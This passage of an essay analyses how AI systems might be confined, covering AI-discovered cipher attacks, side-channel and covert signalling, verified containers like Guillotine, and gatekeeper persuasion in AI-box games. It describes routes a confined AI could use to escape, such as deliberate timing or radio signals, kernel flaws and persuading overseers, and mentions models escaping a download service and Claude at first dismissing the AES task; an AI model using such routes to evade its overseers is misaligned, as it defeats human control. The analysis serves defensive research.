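| AES-128 cut to 7 rounds | 2^99 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | The full cipher has 10 rounds |
| LEA cut to 13 rounds | 2^86 | Under an hour on a desktop | The full cipher has 24 rounds |

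The attack doesn't apply to other lattice schemes in NIST's programme, and the computation it needs still grows exponentially with key size. HAWK's designers could have restored the security margin by doubling the key size, but small keys were much of HAWK's appeal. NIST reports that they have since withdrawn it. Meanwhile, an anonymous preprint had described a weaker attack that used a different method. Its author later attributed the attack to OpenAI's GPT-5.6, so models from more than one company could find attacks on HAWK.

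The AES result is much less alarming. In *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*, Nasr and Carlini describe how Mythos Preview improved a 2013 attack that had to guess nine bytes of the key. The new version guesses one byte fewer, which saves a factor of 256, and other changes bring the total speed-up to between 200 and 800 times. But the attacker must still persuade the key's owner to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, about 6.5 × 10^32 bytes. When the attack is rebalanced to use less data and more time, it improves on the 2013 attack by only about 2.7 bits overall, or a factor of six or seven.

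Mythos Preview also broke 13 rounds of LEA, an international standard for small devices, though Anthropic has yet to publish the details. In related tests, two Claude models recovered the key of the full SpoC cipher with just two queries. A third model found an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an encryption scheme that never became a standard, and turned it into a working attack. A reduction can therefore fail because of a proof error that reviewers missed, as well as because of a false assumption.

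AI attacks reduced the security of a weakened version of the heavily studied AES by a few bits, and that of less studied schemes by far more. This suggests that people's past failure to break a scheme is still some evidence that it will resist AI. The sample is small, though, and the models did not put equal effort into each target.

### Refuted hypotheses about hardness

In October 2026, a month before the lattice papers, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a belief many theorists had relied on for years. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n switches can be set to satisfy a list of conditions, each requiring at least one of three switches to be in a stated position. According to the hypothesis, the time needed in the worst case grows like 2^(cn), for some constant c above zero. The AI's proof was computer-checked, and researchers posted simpler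 proofs within days, as Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. An internal Claude model had separately found an algorithm that also refutes the hypothesis, with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*.

Deployed ciphers did not rest on this hypothesis. An attacker can describe the search for an AES key as a 3-SAT problem, but this takes a true-or-false variable for each of tens of thousands of logical operations inside the cipher. An algorithm that solved 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(n/log n) steps, with the logarithm in base 2, would refute the hypothesis. For n = 30,000 it would take about 2^2,000 steps, whereas trying every AES-128 key takes 2^128. One-way functions could also exist even if the hypothesis is false, because they need the attacker's running time to grow faster than any polynomial, but not exponentially. They do require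 that P not equal NP, which remains an open question.

Another refutation that month shows how small the practical effect can be. The 3SUM problem asks whether a list contains three numbers that add up to zero, and theorists had assumed that the time needed grows essentially as the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model disproved this, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams published a strengthened version in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992, which saves about 2% of the time on a list of a trillion numbers, ignoring constant factors.

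These refutations still matter for confinement because they bear on how far expert opinion can be trusted. Goldreich's only justification for assuming that one-way functions exist was that a large community of researchers believed it. Researchers had a similar, though probably less firm, belief in the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and that belief turned out to be wrong.

### The lattice papers of November 2026

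On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, presenting results that unreleased Claude models found. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm for structured lattice problems.

Plain LWE with 1,000 unknowns and 1,000 equations needs a table of a million random coefficients. Ring-LWE, a structured version, needs only 1,000, which form the first row. Each later row shifts the one above it one place to the right and reverses the sign of the number that wraps round, so (2, 7, 5) leads to (−5, 2, 7) and then (−7, −5, 2). Module-LWE builds its table from several blocks of this kind. The pattern saves much storage and time, but attackers may be able to exploit it. NIST's 2024 standards ML-KEM (for encryption) and ML-DSA (for signatures) both use structured lattices.

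According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, the algorithm takes quasi-polynomial time when the problem's size grows in a certain way. As an invented example, suppose an old attack takes 2^(n/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log n)^3), with base-2 logarithms. At n = 512, the old attack takes 2^128 steps and the new one takes 2^729, so the new attack is useless. At n = 16,384, the old one takes 2^4,096 and the new one takes 2^2,744. Neither could ever run, but the number of steps grows much more slowly for the new attack.

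The real algorithm is practically useless against the standards people use. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 researchers who assessed the papers, found that even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would not be enough to break the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) instead gives 2^1000 as the number of quantum bits needed, which would be just as impractical. Coin Insider's *Anthropic Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat, CIRG Says* reports that the papers also don't improve any attack that runs on ordinary computers.

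Anthropic says the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, such as those behind plain LWE. Its long-term confidence in structured lattices fell, and it called the result "a limited signal" that someone might later find weaknesses in them. The head of a cryptocurrency software firm is much more dismissive in The Block's *A complete nothingburger* (2026). That verdict is about right for anyone deciding whether a bank's messages are safe this week.

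That judgment is too dismissive of the assumption. One of the main reasons to rely on a lattice problem is that a modest increase in size should make it much harder to break. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the reviewers concluded that if the standards grew in a certain way, their security against quantum computers would increase much more slowly than people had believed. The reviewers expect improvements to the attack soon, and they see the key question as whether any improvement could reduce the computation needed to break the actual standards.

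### What this means for the encrypted box

The efficient forms of FHE use structured lattices. After the papers appeared, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, sorted the main schemes by whether the papers affected their assumptions. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers* reports that he classed the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS as affected, and GSW, a very inefficient scheme that relies on plain LWE, as unaffected.

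"Affected" here means that the new algorithm applies in theory to the kind of problem these schemes use, not that anyone can read their ciphertexts. But the reviewers' reassuring figures are for ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and they don't automatically apply to FHE. ML-KEM's secret has at most 1,024 numbers, while FHE systems commonly use 32,768 or 65,536. FHE systems also keep the errors much smaller relative to the modulus, to leave room for them to grow during the computation, which makes a lattice problem of a given size easier. Someone would have to work out separately how much computation the new attack would need against an FHE system.

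The original box has a more definite problem, because the assumption behind it would have failed against an attacker with a large quantum computer. Christiano told the commenter that FHE depended on ideal lattices, referring to the kind of scheme that Gentry had just invented. According to the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a quantum computer could break that scheme in polynomial time when the scheme uses its usual lattice structure. That is much worse for the defender than the quasi-polynomial time of the November result. The attack doesn't break later FHE schemes, because they moved to other lattice problems.

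Operators could respond by using plain LWE, but the box would run more slowly without the pattern that makes the tables small. If it became another 100 times slower, the encrypted Llama prompt that took 94.5 seconds on one chip would take more than two and a half hours. Plain LWE may also prove insecure. *Beyond LWE* considers what cryptographers could fall back on if a quantum computer solved a problem whose solution would break both ordinary and structured lattice assumptions.

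Confinement has one advantage over ordinary encryption, which is that the operators hold all the ciphertext and can erase it after the run. The hardness assumption then has to hold only until they erase it, unless a copy has got out. With ordinary encryption, an eavesdropper can record a message today and keep it for decades, waiting for a better attack.

### Larger margins and hybrid schemes

The simplest precaution is to choose a bigger key than seems necessary. HAWK shows how well this works against an attack that is faster but still exponential. Breaking HAWK-512 was supposed to take 2^150 steps, and breaking HAWK-1024 still takes 2^182 after the attack. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate* reports that a more pessimistic method of counting now puts the two at about 2^81 and 2^147 steps. By that count, HAWK-1024 would be roughly as secure as HAWK-512 was supposed to be, and breaking HAWK-512 would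 take close to Eve's budget of 2^80 steps.

A margin helps less against a quasi-polynomial attack. In the invented formulas above, doubling n from 16,384 to 32,768 squares the work required for the old attack, from 2^4,096 to 2^8,192, but raises the work for the new one only from 2^2,744 to 2^3,375. No reasonable increase in parameter size would have helped against a break like SIKE's, which ran on a laptop against full-size parameters.

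Hybrid schemes protect against that kind of sudden failure. Two people who want a shared key can agree on one key with a lattice scheme and another with a scheme based on different mathematics, then XOR the two to get the final key. An attacker who has broken only one of the schemes is still missing the other key, which is random, and so knows nothing about the final key. The review group recommends hybrids, along with systems designed so that their owners can replace a broken scheme quickly. It would also like NIST to standardise a wider range of public-key systems, even if some are less efficient.

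Hybrids add little computation to key exchange but a great deal to FHE. The operators could encrypt the AI under one FHE scheme and run that encrypted computation as a program under a second. Someone who broke the outer layer would find only the ciphertext of the inner one. But the slowdowns multiply, so two layers that each made the computation 20,000 times slower would together make it 400 million times slower.

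The second layer would also need a different hardness assumption, but the practical FHE schemes all use lattices. Buterin said researchers "desperately need" other building blocks for computing on encrypted data, at least as a backup. He suggested hiding logic gates inside a mathematical object of around a gigabyte. That would rely on a new assumption with little history of failed attacks, so it would be more useful alongside lattices than in place of them.

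The advice to replace a broken scheme quickly suits a bank, which can change its software and continue operating. It helps less with an AI that could do irreversible harm after one escape. The operators could stop the run as soon as they learned of an attack on the scheme, but they would have to learn of it before anyone used it.

### Testing assumptions with AI

If AI is the strongest codebreaker available, designers can use it to attack a scheme before anyone relies on it. Anthropic proposes this for new standards and has helped academics build CryptanalysisBench, a collection of ciphers for measuring how well models break them. Vaikuntanathan, an MIT computer scientist, told NPR that only attempts by the best AI models to break cryptography would make people trust it more.

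This kind of test suits the encrypted box better than it suits a sandbox, because a sandbox has to hold the new model itself, while the encryption only has to withstand codebreakers outside the box. Those systems are already in use, so the operators can run them on the lattice problem first. If the strongest of them fail after a serious effort, that is evidence about the same systems that might attack the box.

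Failed attacks are evidence of security only if the effort was real, which is harder to confirm than it sounds. When Anthropic first asked Claude to improve the attacks on AES, Claude refused to engage, and early runs ended with messages saying that there was nothing easy to find. Claude found the attack only after a researcher had repeatedly told it to look for something new. If the researcher had stopped at the first answer, the record would have contained one more failed attempt on AES, which would have been almost no evidence that AES is secure.

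Outsiders also need to know which attacks have been tried. The Free Press Journal reports that AI companies hold their strongest models privately and will need to disclose what they tried, what withstood attack and how much effort they spent. Even successful attacks take time to reach the public. Anthropic told HAWK's designers about its attack in June and published it at the end of July, and it shared the lattice results with outside cryptographers two weeks before releasing them. These delays were sensible, but anyone running an AI in a box in the meantime would have been relying on out-of-date evidence.

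Checking the results is also slow. Mythos Preview took about a week to find the AES attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. An attack that recovers real keys is much easier to check, since anyone can run it. For other attacks, machine-checked proofs can help, although Green notes that an expert still has to confirm that the theorem the computer checked is the one people care about.

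Better codebreaking does not always hurt the guards, because hardness also protects anyone who hides something from an inspector with less computing power. With the encrypted box, however, the guards need the problem to stay hard.

### Doing without an assumption

The one-time pad and the mathematics behind the MPC box are as secure now as they were before AI could break ciphers, because a better algorithm can't extract information that isn't there. If AI keeps overturning beliefs about which problems are hard, this security will become a stronger reason to accept the MPC box's drawbacks.

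Christiano's hope of proving an FHE box secure without any assumption is harder to fulfil. A proof that no feasible codebreaker could ever succeed would also show that P differs from NP. To avoid having to show that, researchers would have to prove something narrower, such as that the particular people and machines near the box will not happen to carry out a computation that breaks it. That proof would need a detailed description of everything nearby, which the operators did not need under the original reduction.

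The MPC box doesn't need a proof of that kind, but operators who chose it would have doubts about cables, walls and power supplies instead of about mathematics.

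## What the proofs leave out: hardware, software and physical effects

A cryptographic proof describes a function that takes a key and a message and returns a result. The device that computes the function can also leak information through side channels that the proof leaves out, such as its running time, power use and radio noise.

The classic demonstration that a side channel can reveal a key is Paul Kocher's 1996 paper *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, which used timing measurements to attack systems that raise a number to a secret power. A simple program for this works through the secret one bit at a time, squaring a number at every step and doing an extra multiplication only when the bit is 1. A secret of 1111 therefore takes longer than one of 1000, but that difference alone would reveal only how many 1s there are. Each multiplication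 also takes slightly more or less time depending on the numbers involved, so an attacker who knows the messages can calculate which runs should be slow if a guess about the first few bits is right. These predictions account for some of the variation in the measured times only if the guess is correct.

On a 120-MHz PC, one run took about 420 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of only 0.235 milliseconds, or 0.06%. With 250 measurements, the test still favoured the right guess over a wrong one 88% of the time, and a mistake showed up later because further guesses stopped matching the times. Guessing all 256 bits of the secret at once could take 2^256 attempts. Because the program handled the bits in 128 pairs with four possible values each, guessing pair by pair takes about 512 attempts, not counting corrections.

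None of this contradicts a security proof, because the proof assumes an attacker who cannot measure time. News reports in 2023 wrongly claimed that AI had broken Kyber, the lattice scheme that NIST later standardised as ML-KEM. Cloudflare's *No, AI did not break post-quantum cryptography* (2023) explains that the researchers had applied machine learning to side-channel measurements and had not broken the scheme itself. Power consumption is one such side channel, because circuits use more power when more bits switch. For example, adding 127 and 64 takes slightly more energy than adding 64 and 64.

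The obvious defence against timing attacks is to make every operation take the same time. Kocher warned that this is hard, because compilers and memory caches introduce unintended timing variations, and slow, because every operation must take as long as the slowest case. Delaying the answer until a fixed time may not help either, since power use can still drop when the computation finishes, revealing how long it took. Random delays are a weaker defence than they seem, because the number of measurements an attacker needs grows only as the square of the noise. If a delay makes the timings 100 times noisier, the attacker needs 10,000 times as many measurements.

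### From accidental leaks to deliberate signals

Kocher preferred a defence called blinding. The device multiplies each message by a secret random number before the computation and corrects the result afterwards, so the attacker no longer knows which numbers the device is working on. Kocher noted that blinding would not stop leaks from a device maliciously designed so that its running times had sharp peaks corresponding to the bits of the secret. People who confine an AI have to plan for this possibility, which buyers of cipher chips can usually dismiss.

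A cipher leaks by accident, so a listener can use only the variation the hardware happens to produce, whereas a confined program can create variation deliberately. It could double its running time to send a 1, a far larger change than 0.06%. A signal 100 times stronger than an accidental leak cancels the benefit of making the timings 100 times noisier. The program can also repeat its message, use an error-correcting code, and choose which fact to send. If it gets any response from outside, it can learn which routes work and drop the others. An encrypted run avoids these problems because its physical traces depend only on the ciphertext, but an ordinary sandbox doesn't.

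A confined AI can leak information through these signals only if someone receives them. An attacker who times a cipher is deliberately listening, but nobody may be looking for a confined AI's signals. Operators who control the building can make it less likely that anyone picks them up, though a second AI system with a microphone or a power meter would be a capable listener. Cloudflare reports that deep learning, which researchers began applying to side-channel attacks in 2016, greatly reduced the number of power measurements needed to extract a key.

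### Circuits that used effects nobody had modelled

Two experiments show how easily a search can find physical effects missing from the designer's model. Both used evolutionary algorithms, which test a set of designs, keep the best, change them at random and test again.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, evolved a circuit on a chip whose internal connections can be set by software. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone with at most 100 logic cells and no clock. Many people thought this impossible because a cell reacts in a few billionths of a second, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a thousandth of a second. Testing 50 designs in each of 5,000 generations, at about five seconds per test, took two to three weeks.

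The final circuit worked with only 32 cells. Some of those cells had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit worked less well when Thompson held them at a constant value. They probably influenced their neighbours through the power wiring or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit worked perfectly over the 10°C range in which it had evolved, but not when it was much hotter or colder. Its score also fell by about 7% when Thompson moved it to another part of the same chip.

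*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search for ten-transistor circuits that would produce a steady 25 kHz signal. Half of the 20 runs succeeded. Some other circuits scored well without producing a signal of their own, because they used tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and picked up radio waves from nearby PCs. Some of the successful circuits stopped working when a soldering iron on a nearby bench was disconnected from the mains. In earlier experiments, circuits had come to rely on the oscilloscope used to measure them. The successful circuits did not work in simulation, even though the researchers included all the stray capacitance they expected.

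These results are only indirect evidence about AI. The algorithms could rewire the hardware, which an ordinary program can't do, and they received a score from the real hardware after every attempt. Thompson notes that conventional designers use clocks and separate modules to keep a circuit's behaviour simple enough to understand, and the same constraints leave a program fewer physical effects to exploit. A confined AI that never learned whether its signals arrived could not search by trial and error, and would have to work out from its knowledge of physics what might get through. Operators can therefore improve confinement considerably by denying it sensors and replies. This is harder to do during training, which scores a model over a very large number of attempts.

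The experiments are stronger evidence against any claim to have modelled every relevant effect. Bird and Layzell had working circuits on the bench and still couldn't reproduce them in simulation.

### Schemes that tolerate some leakage

Cryptographers responded to side channels by adding them to the adversary model. In *Physically Observable Cryptography*, Micali and Reyzin (2003) let the attacker make physical observations, then considered which limits on those observations would be realistic. Their best-known limit is that only computation leaks information, so memory that a device isn't currently using leaks nothing. This is often a fair approximation, but it can fail because memory chips can hold their contents briefly after losing power.

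Later researchers limited the quantity of leakage instead. *Survey*, by Alwen, Dodis and Wichs, describes a model in which the attacker can repeatedly choose what to learn about the key, as long as the total stays below a fixed number of bits. Suppose a key has 1,000 random bits and the attacker learns 200 bits about it. By the theorem on gain functions, this multiplies the chance of guessing the key by at most 2^200, from 2^-1,000 to at most 2^-800. The designer then needs a scheme that stays secure when the attacker knows that much.

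A device that runs for years will leak more than any fixed limit on total leakage. *Cryptography Against Continuous Memory Attacks* describes schemes that keep changing the key, so that the limit applies to each period separately. Those schemes also had to restrict the type of leakage, often by assuming that data leaks only while a computation is using it.

*Protecting Circuits from Leakage* (Faust, Rabin and colleagues, 2010) contains the result most relevant to confinement. It shows how to transform any circuit into one that computes the same results but tolerates certain kinds of leakage, provided that one small component, which supplies random values, doesn't leak at all. Because the transformation works for any circuit, it should also work for one running a program that is trying to leak. It addresses the malicious device better than blinding does, because it requires no assumptions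 about the program's intentions.

The designers do have to assume something about the hardware, typically that each internal value leaks separately, with its own random errors. This may not hold in practice, since cells in Thompson's circuit affected one another with no wires between them. UCL Crypto Group's *Leakage Resilient Crypto Overview* (2011) lists the assumptions of independent leakage and limited leakage among the issues still open, along with computing overhead. *A Survey of Leakage-Resilient Cryptography* (Kalai and Reyzin, 2019) reported considerable progress, but claimed provable defences against only some side-channel attacks.

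Someone would also have to certify the limit on leakage for the machine that runs the AI. A testing laboratory can measure a smart card's leakage while the card does its one job. Even then, Cloudflare calls estimating the leakage one of the challenging parts of the field, and would welcome stronger attacks because they would give better estimates. Measuring an AI's computer during normal use would reveal little about how much the AI could send if it tried. The laboratory would need a limit that holds for every program the computer could run, but measurements, like capability tests, give only a lower bound.

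Physics can set an upper limit on how much information a known channel carries. Suppose engineers can guarantee that, outside a metal cage, the computer's radio signal has at most a millionth of the power of the background noise over a bandwidth of one million hertz. Shannon's formula then limits the channel to about 1.4 bits a second. That would prevent a large model from copying itself out by radio in any reasonable time. But it still allows about 125,000 bits a day, far more than Schroeder de Witt's example needs, and the engineers would need similar limits for sound, heat, the power cable and any other channel out of the cage.

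### What Spectre showed about the seL4 proofs

Some real software systems have proofs nearly as impressive as those in cryptography. In 2009 the developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, published a machine-checked proof that its roughly 8,700 lines of C do what a formal specification requires. Researchers later proved that the kernel also enforces a form of noninterference between the programs it runs. A confinement system built on seL4 would avoid many of the ordinary programming errors that attackers look for.

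These proofs assume that the hardware works as its manual describes, and they leave out timing. In January 2018 researchers revealed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit timing. While a fast processor waits for data, it predicts which instructions will come next and starts running them. If the prediction is wrong, it discards the results, so the program still computes the right answer. But the discarded work may have brought data into the cache, a small, fast memory, and the processor will read that data more quickly later. A program that measures how long reads take can learn about data it has no permission to read.

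Spectre doesn't refute the seL4 theorems, because the final values in memory are still the ones specified in the processor's manual. In Goguen and Meseguer's notation, out(w, u) is everything user u sees after the commands w. The seL4 proof treats the values a program can read as part of that output, but not the time it takes to read them. If the definition of security includes that time, the same kernel on the same processor can violate it.

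The developers had said openly that they excluded timing, so careful readers of the assumptions weren't misled. But years of failed attacks can count in favour of a hardness assumption and not of an exclusion, because excluding timing from a proof doesn't involve claiming that timing is safe. The processors that Spectre affects had been in use for many years before anyone published the attack.

### Three proposals for confining an AI

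Three recent proposals apply this kind of engineering to AI. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that the software carrying out an AI agent's requests will obey a policy. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) claims provable safety against an AI of unlimited intelligence. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) redesigns the computer itself.

| Proposal | What it offers | Trusted computing base | What it leaves out |
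|---|---|---|---|
| Moon and Varshney | A proof that no sequence of requests makes the software break its policy | The policy, the match between model and running software, the proof checker and compiler, and the code that passes on the AI's requests | Timing, side channels, flaws in Python, the kernel or the hardware, and the meaning of what the AI writes |
| Wang and colleagues | A proof that every command reaching the controlled machine is acceptable | The rule checker, Linux, a security chip, the signing terminals and the private keys | Physical attacks and gaps in the rules |
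| Mickens and colleagues | A design, with no theorem | Special processors, the supervising software, a detector of misbehaviour and physical kill switches | A definition of misbehaviour |

### Containment Verification

An agent framework is ordinary software that receives a model's requests, such as reading a file or using a tool, and carries them out. Moon and Varshney treat the model as a procedure with no body that could return any request the framework accepts. They verify PocketFlow, a very small framework, with four types of request. The policy lets the model read files only in a chosen folder, use only approved tools, and run for only a set number of steps.

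The proof compares an abstract description of the framework, which captures the policy, with a concrete one, which captures how the software works. The two start in matching states. Moon and Varshney prove that whenever the states match, anything the concrete version does in response to a request has a counterpart in the abstract version, and the resulting states also match. By induction, the states match after any number of requests. Since the abstract version never breaks the policy, neither does the concrete one. The proof needs no hardness assumption, and it holds however intelligent the AI is, because any plan reaches the framework as a series of requests.

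To apply the theorem to a running computer, the operators must also assume that the AI can affect the outside only through those requests. A flaw in Python or the Linux kernel could make this assumption false. Moon and Varshney mention a Linux flaw called Copy Fail that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. They state this limitation clearly, compare it to the seL4 proof's exclusion of hardware faults, and recommend running a sandbox underneath.

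They also argue that this assumption, unlike assumptions about how a model behaves, does not weaken as AI improves. That seems only partly right. A more capable AI doesn't add flaws to the kernel, but it is more likely to find existing ones, as the models that escaped through OpenAI's download service did. The proof holds equally for every AI, but confidence in its main premise should fall as AI gets better at finding flaws.

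The guarantee also depends on how much the framework permits. If the approved tools include a general command line, the theorem guarantees only that the AI will use an approved tool and places no limit on the commands it types.

A correct proof can also establish nothing useful if the specification is flawed, as happened when Moon and Varshney used language models to write formal specifications. In one comparison, a model that had access to the software's code left blank a field that a safety rule was supposed to check. A rule that every recorded file must be in the right folder is automatically true if the software records no files. The proof checker accepted the result, and so did three automatic tests designed to catch poor specifications. Moon and Varshney propose another test for this error.

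### Governable AI

Wang and colleagues put a rule checker between the AI and whatever it controls, for instance a car. If the AI asks for a turn that is too sharp at the current speed, the checker can substitute the sharpest turn the rules allow. They assume that the AI wants a catastrophe, knows the complete design and can identify every vulnerability. In return, they make three assumptions in the defenders' favour:

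- The AI and the car's controller run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks.
- People can write rules that prevent the harm if a machine enforces them.

Most of the proof concerns digital signatures. The owners sign the rule checker and the rules with private keys that never leave special chips. A signature covers a file's hash, a short string computed from the file, and the controller loads a file only if its hash matches the signed one. If no two files share a hash and nobody else can sign, the controller is running the checker and rules that the owners signed. That checker turns every command into one the rules accept, and by the third assumption such commands are safe.

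As written, the proof assumes that hashes never collide. This can't be true, because there are 2^257 possible 257-bit files and only 2^256 possible 256-bit hashes. Cryptographers assume instead that nobody can find a collision within a stated amount of computation. Wang and colleagues could repair the proof by limiting the AI's computation but not its intelligence. Their claim would then rest on the hardness assumptions behind the signatures.

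The larger gap is that the approved software may contain flaws. A signature shows only that the controller loaded the file its owners approved. The prototype relies on Linux to keep every program except the checker away from the car's controls, and an adversary that knows every vulnerability could exploit those in that copy of Linux after it had loaded with a valid signature. Wang and colleagues reasonably expect engineers to verify the rule checker completely, since it is small and simple, but Linux has tens of millions of lines of code. They cite the security chip as the defense against attacks on the operating system, but the chip only checks that the software is unaltered when it loads and can't detect flaws already in it.

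Software attacks are also hard to separate from physical ones. Wang and colleagues exclude hardware attacks but include software attacks that target hardware. Rowhammer, an effect researchers described in 2014, makes the second kind possible. A program that repeatedly reads the same memory cells can flip bits in neighbouring cells that it has no permission to change. The proof does not describe memory in which this could happen. Keeping the AI on a separate device makes such an attack much harder, because the AI would first need some influence over what the controller's memory does.

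In their main experiment, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, to plan routes through grids. On 7 × 7 grids, it succeeded 10% of the time alone and 100% when the checker rejected illegal moves and let it try again. The checker clearly helps with mistakes, but this model was not trying to get past it. Separate tests confirmed that the controller refused altered files and blocked an unauthorised program from the controls. The design would be a useful safeguard for driving, where people can write many of the rules as formulas. For a general-purpose AI, the third assumption is as hard to meet as Villa and colleagues' undefined condition for harm.

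### Guillotine

Mickens and colleagues start from the weakness that Spectre exposed. On an ordinary processor, a confined program shares caches and other circuits with the hypervisor, the software that supervises it, so each leaves traces that the other might detect. Guillotine gives them separate processor cores and separate memory. The model's cores have no wires to the hypervisor's memory, but the hypervisor can pause the model, inspect its memory or cut its power. To use a network or a disk, the model leaves a request in a small shared area, which the hypervisor can carry out or refuse.

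The separation should work even if the AI has read the full design, because the AI can't send a signal along a wire that isn't there. It should therefore also satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, even though one of the stated aims is to stop the AI from learning how its container works. The shared area is still a possible channel, since the AI can vary the timing of its requests and observe how long the answers take. Separate cores can also share a power supply and a room, which are other possible channels. A bigger concern is that the trusted computing base includes a detector of misbehaviour, which Mickens and colleagues leave as a black box. They recommend proving the hypervisor correct, as the seL4 developers did with their kernel, but nobody can prove the detector correct without a definition of what it should detect.

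Guillotine also includes measures in case all this fails. The operators can disconnect the cables, damage them so that they need replacing, or destroy the data centre by fire or flooding. If the hypervisor and the control console lose contact, the system goes offline automatically. Any three of the seven administrators can tighten the restrictions, but loosening them takes five. If the AI had a 10% chance of winning over each administrator independently, it would have about a 1 in 5,700 chance of winning over at least five. The true chance could be much higher, because an argument that works on one administrator may well work on the others.

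The proposals would be stronger together. Moon and Varshney's verified framework could run on Guillotine's hardware, which would address some of the timing channels their proof omits. The benefit would depend on which gaps remain. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that when evidence comes from test environments, a claim about deployment can be no stronger than the weakest evidence it needs. If engineers thought there was a one in ten chance that the AI could find a usable flaw in the kernel, they could be at most 90% confident in a container that depends on that kernel. Reducing the chance of breaking the container's encryption from 2^-40 to 2^-80 would not raise that limit.

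## Persuasion: a weakness with no hardness assumption

Verified software and separate hardware don't limit how the AI's answers affect the person who reads them. An AI that can't get past the software could still ask a gatekeeper to let it out. Operators who rely on a gatekeeper are assuming that the gatekeeper won't be persuaded, and a cryptographer would want that assumption written down.

### The assumption written out

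The stream cipher's assumption was that no test running for 2^80 steps has an advantage above 2^-40 against G. The equivalent for persuasion would be:

*No communicator that runs for at most T steps and sends at most n bits can get a gatekeeper, drawn at random from population D, to release it with probability above e.*

Operators could set n at 100,000 bits, which is about 2,000 words of plain text, take D to be the trained staff of one company, and ask for an e of one in a million. The winning condition is clearer than Villa and colleagues' undefined condition for harm, because anyone can see whether the gatekeeper released the AI. But the limit T excludes very little, since writing a persuasive message takes far fewer steps than breaking a cipher.

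The assumption also has no size parameter. Adding one bit to a key doubles the work of a brute-force search, but nobody knows how to make a person twice as hard to persuade. Adding gatekeepers looks like the best substitute but, as with Guillotine's administrators, one argument may work on all of them. If the AI has a 5% chance of finding such an argument, a panel that must agree unanimously to release it would do so at least 5% of the time, whatever the panel's size.

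No reduction connects persuasion to a problem that researchers have studied. Anyone could turn a successful Eve into a test for G, but an AI that persuaded its gatekeeper would not give anyone a way to solve such a problem. If the gatekeeper's job includes releasing an AI that turns out to be safe, some messages and evidence must be able to persuade the gatekeeper, and security depends on a dangerous AI being unable to imitate them.

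The value e is also an average over D. Suppose one gatekeeper in 100 would give in to any skilled persuader and the other 99 never would. The AI succeeds 1% of the time against a gatekeeper picked at random, but every time if it can identify the weak one and talk to them. For some lattice problems, there is a proof that random instances are as hard as the worst case, but nobody has proved anything similar about persuading gatekeepers.

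### What trials could establish

Without a reduction, operators would have to estimate e by experiment. Suppose 300 people each talk to the AI once and all refuse to release it. If the true rate were 1%, the probability of 300 refusals would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the operators can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1% per conversation. But at a rate of 1%, the probability of at least one release in 1,000 independent conversations would be 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%.

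Real conversations may not be independent. If 1% of people always give in and everyone else never does, a company with five gatekeepers has only a 5% chance of employing a weak one, however many conversations they have. A trial with 300 different people can't distinguish this case from one where everybody has a 1% chance of giving in each time. Testing the same people repeatedly would help, but while a cryptanalyst can attack the same cipher a billion times from the same starting state, people remember arguments from earlier trials.

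A large AI company could afford bigger trials. To keep the chance of release over 1,000 independent conversations below 1%, operators would need an e of about one in 100,000, which takes roughly 300,000 refusals to establish. If each conversation lasted two hours and participants earned £12 an hour, their pay would total £7.2 million.

The result would still apply only to the persuader the company had tested. As with containers, a weak attacker's failures don't show that a strong one would fail, and the only way to test the strong one is to let it talk to people. The participants would also know they were in an experiment, so it would be unclear how far their refusals or releases carried over to a real decision.

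### The AI-box games

The best-known trials had one human persuader and a handful of gatekeepers. In 2002 Yudkowsky argued that a superhuman AI could talk its way out of any box, and offered to play the AI in a private text chat against people who were sure they could refuse. According to his web page, Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March, with $10 at stake, and David McFadzean in July, with $20. Each gatekeeper would receive the money if the AI was still in the box at the end, but both released it. Yudkowsky wrote that July in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*, that the second game took about four hours.

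Yudkowsky wrote down a full set of rules only after the second game, though he says he had followed the rules for the AI player in both. Some rules favour the gatekeeper, who can refuse to release the AI for any reason or none. The AI player can't offer real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily releases the AI. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a dangerous machine hasn't lost. Other rules favour the AI. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours and can't consult friends. The AI player may lie and decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so a promised cure for cancer works if the AI player says it does.

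The players keep the conversations secret. In another message, Yudkowsky explained that people who read a transcript would say *that* wouldn't have convinced them. This is a fair worry, since an argument aimed at one person may look weak to everyone else. But secrecy also keeps others from learning why the gatekeepers gave in. Cryptographers publish their attacks so that others can check them and designers can repair the system, but nobody can train gatekeepers to resist an argument they have never seen.

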